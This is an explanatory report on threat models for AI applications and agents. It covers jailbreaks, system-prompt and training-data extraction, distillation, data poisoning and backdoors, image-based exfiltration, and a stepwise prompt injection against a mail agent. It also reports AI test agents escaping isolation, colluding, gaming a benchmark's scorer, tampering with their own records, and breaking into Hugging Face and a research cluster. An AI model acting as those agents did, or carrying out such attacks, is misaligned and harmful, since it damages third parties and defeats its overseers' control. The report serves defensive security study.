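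Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about a model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack, they know little or nothing about it and use the system as anyone could. *Gray-box* attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case.

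Attackers can also gain knowledge during an attack. Anyone can study a model with public weights, and an attack developed on such a model may work on a closed one. Attackers can learn about a closed model by querying it, too. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

These levels mainly concern the model, whereas the sender of the invoice message needs to know about the deployment, specifically whether the company has an AI assistant that can search and send mail. The sender can simply guess, because messages cost almost nothing. If one company in a thousand has an assistant that would obey, an attacker who writes to 100,000 companies will succeed at about 100 of them without knowing in advance which ones.

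### Five positions

| Position | Access | Knowledge needed | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Query access | Little at first; more with each attempt | Forbidden outputs, hidden instructions, or data and actions that belong to the operator |
| Outside author of content | Resource control | That a model will probably read the content, and roughly what it can do | The user's data, actions in the user's name, or a misled user |
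| Supplier of models, data or tools | Training data control, model control, or control of a tool | How customers use the product, but little about any one of them | Hidden behaviour that works on many customers |
| Another user or agent on the same system | Query access, plus shared memory, files or messages | How the system stores and reuses shared material | Other users' data, or influence over their results |
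| Insider or network intruder | Accounts, servers, source code, sometimes the model | Internal details, up to white-box knowledge | Large amounts of data, model weights, money or lasting access |

A malicious supplier attacks before the customer installs anything. Publishers sometimes distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their contents. An attacker can also offer a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived the customer's own training and even additional safety training. Tools carry a similar risk because the agent relies on the supplier's description of what a tool does. Baek and colleagues list false descriptions and malicious registrations among the known attacks.

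Other users of the same system are easy to overlook as attackers because they may have no special rights. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), describes research in which attackers used only ordinary queries to plant material in an agent's memory, which took effect when the agent later retrieved it. If several employees share one mail agent and one set of notes, any of them could do this to the others. In a team of agents, a compromised agent can do the same through shared memory, and may affect agents that never saw the attacker's original text.

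Insiders and network intruders can often bypass the model. Someone with the password to a company's mail server, for example, does not need to trick an assistant into forwarding mail. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional taxonomies, which is reasonable for a work on machine learning, but a company that used only their list would miss some of the simplest ways to steal from it.

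An attacker's resources are separate from their position. *AI Threats*, a book chapter published by No Starch Press, presents a five-level scale that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2024. The lowest level is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is up to about 1,000 specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's help. RAND puts disgruntled employees on the third level alongside crime syndicates, which have the equivalent of ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. An employee may lack the staff and money, but RAND treats their access and inside knowledge as a substitute. The scale is useful for estimating how strong the defences must be, though it combines resources and position.

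Outside attackers can also use money to gain an insider's access. The same chapter describes criminals who set up a fake hotel abroad and used its Wi-Fi to get into guests' computers. One guest was the chief executive of a mining company. Almost a year later, the criminals used the executive's mailbox to tell the finance chief to wire millions of dollars to their account. If the company had used a mail agent, they could also have written to the agent from the executive's trusted address.

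### Is the user the attacker or the victim?

The definitions of prompt injection partly support the view that the user is the main attacker of a chatbot and the main victim of a hijacked agent, since users carry out direct injection and are often the victims of indirect injection. A simple chatbot reads only what its user types, so nobody else can inject anything once it is running. The mail agent reads messages from strangers and can access the user's correspondence, which makes the user an obvious victim.

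A chatbot can also read what other people wrote. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the text the model reads. Suppose a company has such a chatbot for its shared folder. It only returns text, so it is a standalone application. An employee asks for a supplier's bank details, the software retrieves a document that someone has planted, and the employee pays the wrong account. The user is the victim, even though no agent is involved. If all 40 employees can edit the folder, each has 39 colleagues who could attack them this way. One planted document may be enough, and Vassilev and colleagues mention a method called Phantom in which a single poisoned document can serve several different aims.

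The planted document does not need to contain an instruction. A false account number is enough, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it. Xu and colleagues describe this as a shift from manipulating prompts to manipulating evidence. The attack therefore falls outside the definitions used for prompt injection, although the attacker's position and the victim are the same.

The second half of the claim has exceptions too, because users also attack agents. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a user who manipulates an agent's tool calls to run their own commands on the operator's database. OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, a safety report on a computer-use tool, has a category for users who ask the tool to do something harmful and describes training the model to refuse.

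The deployment setting therefore does not determine who attacks whom. A user is a likely attacker if the system can reach something valuable that belongs to someone else, or can produce something the system's owner has forbidden. A user is a likely victim if other people can influence what the system reads and the system can affect the user's assets or decisions. A user can be both. For example, an online shop's assistant that issues refunds and reads product reviews needs protection from customers, who in turn need protection from the people who write the reviews.

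### What each version of the email assistant puts at risk

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises designers to start with assets rather than attacks. Its list includes users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of instructions and of the agent's actions, as well as private data. Microsoft warns that teams often underprotect the abstract assets, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

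For the small company's email assistant, the assets within reach are roughly these:

| Asset | Summariser | Mail agent | Browser assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The pasted message and its summary | The whole mailbox and address book | Also bank statements, accounts and stored files |
| Money | At risk only if the employee acts on a false summary | At risk if someone acts on an email the agent sends | At risk directly, through the bank's website |
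| Credentials | None of the employee's | Permission to use the mail server | Login sessions and perhaps saved passwords |
| Ability to act in the company's name | None | Sending and changing mail | Whatever the employee's logins allow |
| Stored state | None after the task | Notes, drafts and the mailbox itself | Also browser history and website settings |
| The employee's trust and judgement | The main asset at stake | At risk through false reports | At risk through false reports and misleading screens |

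The ability to act is useful to an attacker even without any secret information. For example, an attacker who can send email from the company's real address can persuade a customer to pay into a new account without reading any of the company's messages. The address book is also valuable because it lists people who trust the company. If the mail agent spreads a worm, most of the victims will be people who never chose to use an AI assistant.

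Some assets belong to the companies that provide the assistant. The developer may want to keep its system prompt secret, and the company that trained the model wants to protect its weights. The small company has neither problem, although it may have to pay the bill if an attacker keeps the model running. A list of assets therefore needs to specify whose they are. Otherwise, a designer could spend time protecting weights stored on someone else's servers and overlook the customers in the address book.

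### Old and new security properties

Computer security traditionally classifies harm to an asset as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Confidentiality* means that only permitted people can read the asset, *integrity* means that nobody has changed it without permission, and *availability* means that permitted people can use it when they need it. The mail agent breaches confidentiality if it sends out the bank correspondence, integrity if it changes the account number in an invoice, and availability if it locks the employee out of the mailbox. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where most security specialists would use "confidentiality", because their field has tended to use "privacy" for secrets about a model as well as for personal data.

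Baek and colleagues keep the three traditional properties and add several for agents:

- *Goal integrity*: the agent pursues its authorised objective within its constraints, and no adversary has redirected it.
- *State and knowledge integrity*: nobody has tampered with what the agent observes, remembers or retrieves.
- *Action and authorisation integrity*: the agent's actions stay within the authority that someone has delegated to it.
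- *Interaction and trust integrity*: the agent treats information and instructions according to where they came from and what authority their source has.
- *Oversight and accountability*: supervisors can see consequential actions, trace them to a source and stop them.

They also include physical safety for agents that control machines, which the email assistant does not.

Integrity of state is ordinary data integrity applied to an agent's notes and documents, but it fails differently. If a hidden instruction ends up in the mail agent's notes, the agent wrote it there with valid permission, and an access log shows nothing unusual. So the defender has to record where the content came from as well as which program saved it.

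Authorised action is also an old concern. Xu and colleagues trace the problem of agents misusing their authority to the confused deputy, which Norman Hardy described in 1988, and to the principle of least privilege, stated in a 1975 paper, that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Baek and colleagues point out that individually permitted actions can add up to something that is not permitted, a difficulty that agents make worse. For example, the mail agent may search for bank correspondence and may send mail to new addresses, but it should not do one right after the other because a stranger asked, and a list of permitted functions cannot express this rule.

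Trust between parties resembles authentication, the practice of checking who sent something, but identifying the sender correctly is not enough for an agent. The mail agent may recognize that the invoice message came from outside and still follow its instructions, because the model has no reliable way to give the sender's words less authority than the employee's.

The best candidate for a new property is goal integrity. A conventional program's purpose is built into its code, so the defender can protect it by checking that the code has not changed. The mail agent's objective for the morning exists mostly as text in the model's context. An attacker can replace it without altering any file, and a later inspection would find the model, the program and the permissions unchanged. One could still call this the integrity of a running process, so the principle is old, but the defender has no equally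 simple way to check it.

Oversight combines accountability, an older property that corresponds to repudiation in STRIDE, with the newer power to interrupt a system, which matters more when the system may take hundreds of steps unattended. Oversight is also a control, and losing it does not by itself expose a file or move any money. It makes sense to treat it as something to protect mainly because an attacker, or the agent, might interfere with it.

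The additions mostly apply old ideas to new objects, and many practitioners seem to agree. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report on a public consultation about agent security, found widespread agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

The longer list still helps to locate a failure. "Integrity violation" covers a hijacked objective, a poisoned note and an excessive permission, which call for different repairs. But the longer list's labels overlap. If the mail agent obeys the invoice message, it loses goal integrity, trust integrity, action integrity and confidentiality at once. Baek and colleagues allow several labels for this reason, but their scheme does not record the order of the failures. Goal integrity and action integrity can also fail separately. An attacker might redirect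 the agent to archive all mail from a rival supplier, which the agent can do using only permitted actions. An agent with the right goal might exceed its authority in order to reach it.

### Threats without an attacker

Three events could cause similar damage at the small company. The mail agent could forward the bank correspondence because a stranger sent a message telling it to. It could also send the correspondence to the wrong person because two contacts have the same name. Or an employee could ask the browser assistant to get an expense claim approved, and the assistant could find a manager's account still logged in and use it to approve the claim. Only the first event involves an attacker, but all three are threats in the broad sense of the term.

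Published schemes differ on whether to include failures that no attacker caused. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. Baek and colleagues include an agent's *misalignment*, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers or users intended, only if someone induced it, planted it or could exploit it. Microsoft wants designers to consider adversaries and also accidents, such as people relying on wrong answers or using a system for something it was not built to do.

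The broadest of these schemes, by Xu and colleagues, sorts threats to agents into *endogenous* ones, which come from the agent's own flaws, *exogenous* ones, which come from outside adversaries, and *interaction* threats, which arise as agents deal with tools, their surroundings and each other. Endogenous threats include poor reasoning, forgotten context and biased values, so the scheme covers ordinary failures as well as attacks. However, the boundary between endogenous and exogenous threats is unclear. Xu and colleagues discuss contaminated knowledge sources as a limitation in how agents apply knowledge, which is endogenous, but they also have an exogenous category for poisoning. An attacker who plants a false document exploits a weakness in the agent, so both descriptions are correct. The scheme classifies threats by origin, but some of its endogenous entries are vulnerabilities rather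 than threats.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, combined the cases in another way. The October 2025 version had a single risk category, "misaligned goals", for an assistant that pursues the wrong objective because of misalignment, a misunderstanding or a third party's hidden instructions. This makes sense for someone who trains models, since the model should avoid the wrong objective whatever the cause. An investigator would want to separate the three causes, because only the hidden instructions involve a criminal. OpenAI has also described the user, the model or the website as potentially "misaligned" when writing about a computer-use tool. Dentosal, who quoted that passage on the forum LessWrong, wondered about applying the word to a model's mistake.

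NIST has used both scopes. The 2025 reference work by Vassilev and colleagues covers only adversaries, but in January 2026 NIST published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, the request also covers agents that do harm without malicious input. Such harm can result from *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose.

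The best argument for keeping accidents separate from attacks is that a low probability of failure protects against accidents but not against people who look for the failure. If a failure happens by chance with probability *p* in each interaction, then *N* interactions produce about *pN* failures. Microsoft notes that a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day in a product with enough users. For a small company whose agent reads 100 messages a day, the same failure would happen about once in 27 years. But an attacker who discovers which message causes it can send that message immediately and repeatedly.

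But many controls work whatever the cause. An agent that cannot send mail to new addresses will not leak the bank correspondence that way, whether it is hijacked or makes a mistake. Investigators may also need days to find out whether anyone was behind an incident, and they need somewhere to record it in the meantime. Landwehr and colleagues and VERIS already cover mistakes alongside deliberate acts, and a taxonomy of AI threats can likewise include every cause and make intent a facet.

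The expense claim is harder to place on such a facet. Nobody attacked the company, but "accident" is an odd word for an assistant that worked around an obstacle. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

To test how well its unreleased models could attack software, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

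OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

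The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored them, rather than to steal its answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort did not improve the agents' scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

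At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Between July 13 and July 19, they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

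The evidence about numbers is stronger than the evidence about motives. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but there was so much text that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, adds in a summary of the findings that some agents joined for other reasons, such as to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain credentials. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they did try to tamper with the records of their own work. The investigation did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's cluster, so the account of it is OpenAI's own.

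No single entry describes the incident well, because the agents' position depends on whose assets are in question:

| Part of the incident | The agents' position | Assets | Main properties lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recruit one another on the message board | Other agents on the same system | The assigned tasks and the separation between agents | Trust between parties; oversight |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Network intruders | Hugging Face's servers, credentials and data | Confidentiality and integrity |
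| Agents take over a research cluster | Insiders | OpenAI's computers and credentials | Authorised action; confidentiality |

For Hugging Face, this was a conventional intrusion that would have needed much the same repairs if the intruders had been people. A VERIS record would list an external actor, hacking and a loss of confidentiality, and could add OpenAI's errors in isolating its agents. Howard and Longstaff's chain fits the incident less well, because all of its attacker types are people and its objectives don't include passing a test.

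The AI taxonomies differ on whether the incident is in scope. The one by Vassilev and colleagues excludes it on two grounds, that nobody manipulated the models and that the break-in itself resembles a conventional attack. In the scheme by Xu and colleagues, it would be partly endogenous and partly an interaction threat. Baek and colleagues list specification gaming, which covers agents exploiting the signals that evaluate them. They also define loss of goal integrity as requiring adversarial redirection, and it is less clear whether that happened here. No outsider redirected the group, but OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused was therefore under pressure from another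 party on the same system, even though no person was behind it.

The agents adapted to the defences, so the incident should not be classed as an accident. OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service in early July, which erased an earlier message board, but the agents soon had a new one. The *pN* estimate assumes that failures are not aimed at weak points, whereas these agents sought them out. For planning defences, such a system is more like an attacker than a faulty program, even if nobody intended harm. Intent should therefore have at least three values: a human adversary, an accident, and a system that works around its limits on its own. Other incidents probably belong in the third category. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, and that METR has documented dozens more across the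 major AI companies.

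## Attacks on standalone applications

A standalone application can only return an output, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which could run code on other companies' servers. An attacker can therefore at most make it give a wrong or forbidden answer, reveal someone's secret or waste the operator's money. Some of these outcomes are serious by themselves, and the output can do further harm once a person or another program uses it.

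### Inputs that fool a classifier

The oldest of these attacks target classifiers rather than language models. A classifier takes an input *x*, such as a photo or an email, and returns a label *f(x)*. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, often very small, such that *f(x + δ)* is the label they want. A spammer, for example, needs a message that the filter labels as legitimate but that still sells something.

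An attacker who knows the whole model can calculate how each part of the input affects the label's score, and adjust the input until the label changes. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate these effects by trial and error, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They can also train a substitute model, develop the attack on that, and then try it on the real one. Researchers used such a substitute to get past a commercial email filter.

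Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool it, using simple methods such as cropping or blurring images. In another case, US prosecutors said that a man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. The service's error led to a loss only because a payment system relied on it.

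### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and needs only query access. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common techniques by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, for instance by claiming authority. Others put the request in an unusual form that the safety training did not cover, such as encoded or translated text.

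FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested how well leading models resist such tricks in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the design:

1. The team assembled 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as the missing chapter of a fictional technical manual. The other 44 modify it or follow it up.
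2. The techniques combine into more than 100 million valid variants. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.
3. The team tried the variants on 360 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, it ran the full set only with variants that had passed smaller trials.
4. A variant counted as *universal* if its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was above 75% in at least one of the five domains.

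| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound. Finding no working variants in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true share of about 0.3%, or some 300,000 out of 100 million. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low.

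Timm and colleagues used only *static* attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks take more resources but can succeed where static ones fail. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a program that searched through many versions of each request succeeded in 5.02% of attempts against Fable 5. This is far below the 75% Timm and colleagues required, so the results do not conflict, but an attacker who wants one particular answer doesn't need a universal method. In the same study, single persuasive messages worked in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, so a higher version number does not guarantee better resistance.

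In practice, models differ mostly in how much time and money a jailbreak takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

A clumsy attack can make a model less likely to respond unsafely. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

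A jailbreak directly produces only text, which someone still has to use. Jailbreaks could make that text less useful, because the model has to work from a disguised request. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models on biology questions. The loss of quality was smaller for more capable models, and minimal for the strongest one, Opus 4.6, under nearly all of the attacks. It tended to persist on tasks that required a lot of reasoning.

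### Extracting hidden instructions

Many developers treat their system prompt as a trade secret. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent try to extract the prompts of 41 commercial models. It could choose from 14 single-message tricks and 14 longer conversations, with 20 attempts per model. It ranked each trick *s* by

r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the trick's success rate so far, nₛ the number of times the agent has used it, N the total number of attempts, and c a constant. The second term favours tricks that the agent has rarely tried.

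The agent succeeded with all 41 models, but Zheng and colleagues did not have the real prompts to check the extracted texts against. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different tricks produced similar texts. This is weak evidence that the texts were real prompts, because a model without any hidden instructions might describe its training in similar words each time. Most of the extracted texts were instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, which could come from either a hidden prompt or training.

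Two smaller tests are more convincing. The text extracted from one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, closely matched the prompt others had found in the program's files. Zheng and colleagues also wrote their own prompts for four models. Telling the models not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extraction by only 6.0%, and describing the likely attacks reduced it by 18.4%.

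Extraction is harder if the application shows less. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, write the output as

y = f(M(x | θ)),

where θ is the system prompt, x the user's input, M the model and f whatever the software does to the model's text before the user sees it. In a simple chatbot, f changes nothing. Many newer products show only a final answer or an action, so less information about θ gets through. Li and colleagues tried an older attack on 150 prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. It became less accurate as the prompts got longer, and also when the software removed everything except the final answer.

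They also warn that common measures of success can mislead. In one example, the real prompt told an agent to summarise the user's calendar. A false version that told it to *refuse* scored much higher than a correct paraphrase because it shared more words with the original.

The damage from a leaked prompt depends on what the developer put in it. If it contains only rules about tone and format, a competitor can copy some of the developer's work. A password in the prompt could let the attacker into another system. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume users can discover hidden text, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. The same techniques can make a model recite a retrieved document it was only supposed to summarise.

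### Recovering training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract these parts by supplying the beginning of a text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or the budget ran out. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

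| Model | Attempts needed to get past a refusal | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

For the two models that refused, Ahmed and colleagues used a simple jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends many versions of the same request with random changes, such as swapped letters or odd capitals, until one works. If each version works independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If a model refuses 99.9% of the time, an attacker who automates the requests thus has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 tries and 95% within 3,000.

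Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that earlier research had found to be heavily memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book, so these results do not mean that most books are recoverable. *Fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model on additional examples, can make a model reproduce more memorised text, and some companies offer it to their customers. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning on one author's work made models reproduce memorised passages by unrelated authors.

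The attacker usually has to know part of the text already, so the attack is better suited to showing that a company trained on a certain book than to finding unknown secrets. Personal data are a partial exception. Vassilev and colleagues describe models that were given the start of a text about a person and completed it with email addresses or phone numbers. In such cases the victim may never have used the application, and the damage is complete as soon as the output appears.

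### Copying a model through its answers

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also do it without permission by sending a very large number of questions and collecting the answers. This doesn't recover the original's weights, but it can transfer much of its ability. (Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that did recover some of the internal parameters of commercial models, though only one layer.)

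Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed. Each question can also look harmless. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts and by payment methods and timing shared across accounts.

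In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including these three. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes resellers that hide where requests come from and teams of developers that share premium subscriptions. The agencies and Anthropic are not neutral, and outsiders cannot check the attributions from what they have published.

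Attackers particularly want the reasoning that many models write before they answer, because it is good training material. Companies often hide this reasoning, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attackers who obtained it in 2026 by manipulating their conversations with the models, without breaking into any database. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* said early evidence suggested that new methods had reduced the amount of data attackers collect by around 90 to 99%.

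Distillation fits poorly into any scheme that classifies attacks one output at a time, because every answer may be correct, harmless and addressed to a paying customer. The loss comes from the answers taken together, and the attacker does not need anyone else to act on them.

### Poisoned training data and documents

An attacker can also act before the application exists, by planting text that a developer later uses for training. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

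The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers trained 72 models in all, running each configuration three times and including some extra variation in the amount of clean text.

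The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. An attacker would have needed around 155,000 such documents to poison 0.1% of that data, the share used in an earlier study.

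Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Mixing the poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones instead of 1,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Gibberish is also easy to recognise and not very useful to a criminal, and more complex behaviour might require more documents. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the model's input later, which is easy if the application summarises emails from strangers.

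Poisoning retrieved documents, as in the example of the company's shared folder, is more direct. Besides write access, the attacker needs a document that resembles the expected question closely enough for the software to retrieve it and that leads the model to the wanted answer. It takes effect as soon as the software has indexed it, and stops once someone deletes it. A poisoned model, by contrast, may need new training. (Agents that store memories have a related weakness.)

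### Requests that run up the bill

The operator of an application usually pays for each token that its model reads or writes. If a typical summary has 200 tokens and an attacker gets the model to write 20,000, that request costs about 100 times as much to answer. A user can do this directly and repeatedly, and an outside author can do it with a short hidden instruction. Vassilev and colleagues also describe *energy-latency attacks*, in which attackers design inputs to make a model do as much computation as possible.

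Excessive requests run up the operator's bill and slow the service for other users. The damage ends when the requests stop, unless the operator runs out of money or computing capacity first. OWASP classifies this problem as "unbounded consumption".

### Does the damage stop at the output?

Damage from standalone applications does not always stop at the output, contrary to the usual claim. In distillation and leaks of personal data, the output itself is the loss, while in cost attacks the output hardly matters. In other cases, the damage continues because of the person or system that receives the output.

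Hidden instructions can cause harm when a person acts on the assistant's output. Vassilev and colleagues list false information, recommendations of fraudulent products and links to fake login pages among the possible outputs. A lie can also be more convincing when the assistant restates it. An employee may distrust a clumsy email from an unknown address, but a summary in the assistant's usual neutral style doesn't reproduce the clumsy writing and may leave out the address.

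Some attacks work because other software executes the model's output. Suppose an online shop has a tool that lets staff ask questions about products in plain English. A model turns each question into an SQL command, and other software runs it. If the model also reads customer reviews, a hidden instruction in a review could change the command. A parameterised query would not help, because the model writes the command itself. An application that puts a model's answer straight into a web page has a similar problem, since the answer may contain code that the reader's browser will run. OWASP calls this weakness "improper output handling". The receiving software has to treat the model's output as untrusted input.

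**A display fetches something from it.** Many chat applications turn simple formatting marks into headings, links and images. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use such images to carry data out:

1. A hidden instruction tells the model to include an image from the attacker's server and to write some private text into the image's address.
2. The display reads the formatting mark and requests the image.
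3. The attacker's server receives the request and records the address, including the private text.

The model only writes text, but the application sends a message to an outsider when it displays the image. Nobody has to click on anything, and the image can be too small to see. Such an application fails the test that no output can take effect before a person has seen it, even if its developer never gave the model a tool.

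### What the invoice message can do to the summariser

The small company's summariser cannot find or send the bank correspondence that the sender of the invoice message asks for, although it might report that it has done so. What the sender could achieve with a better-chosen instruction depends partly on how the application displays the summary.

| The sender's aim | Summary displayed as plain text | Display that loads images |
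|---|---|---|
| A false, incomplete or empty summary | Possible | Possible |
| A payment to the wrong account | Only if the employee acts on the summary | Only if the employee acts on the summary |
| Mail that the employee did not paste | Not possible | Not possible |
| Other text in the model's input | Appears on the employee's screen at most | Can reach the sender without a click |
| Sending email in the company's name | Not possible | Not possible |
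| Influence on later summaries | None, because the application keeps nothing | None, because the application keeps nothing |

The fourth row matters because people often paste a whole email thread into the summariser. If the employee pastes only the invoice message, the sender can learn little beyond the system prompt, since the sender wrote the rest. But a thread about an unpaid invoice may include a colleague's earlier reply with the company's bank details, so a summariser with no access to the mailbox could still leak part of the correspondence the sender was after.

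## Attacks on autonomous agents

Unlike the summariser, the mail agent can carry out every part of the hidden instruction in the invoice message. If it does, the attack goes as follows.

1. The employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. The software passes this request to the model, along with a list of functions for reading, searching and sending mail.
2. The model requests the new messages. The software fetches them with the employee's permission to use the mail server and adds them to the model's text, including the hidden instruction.
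3. The model works out its next step from everything it has read so far. If the hidden instruction prevails, the plan changes from sorting mail to finding correspondence about bank details.
4. The model requests a search for that correspondence. The request has the right format and the employee's account permits searches, so the software carries it out.
5. The model reads the results and requests a message to the outside address that includes them. The mail server accepts it as mail from the employee.
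6. The agent returns to the morning's mail and reports that it has finished.
7. If the agent keeps notes, it may record that correspondence about bank details goes to that address, and send more of it next week.

The attack depends on the third step, which takes place inside the model. In the other steps, the software works as designed, and a permissions check finds nothing wrong.

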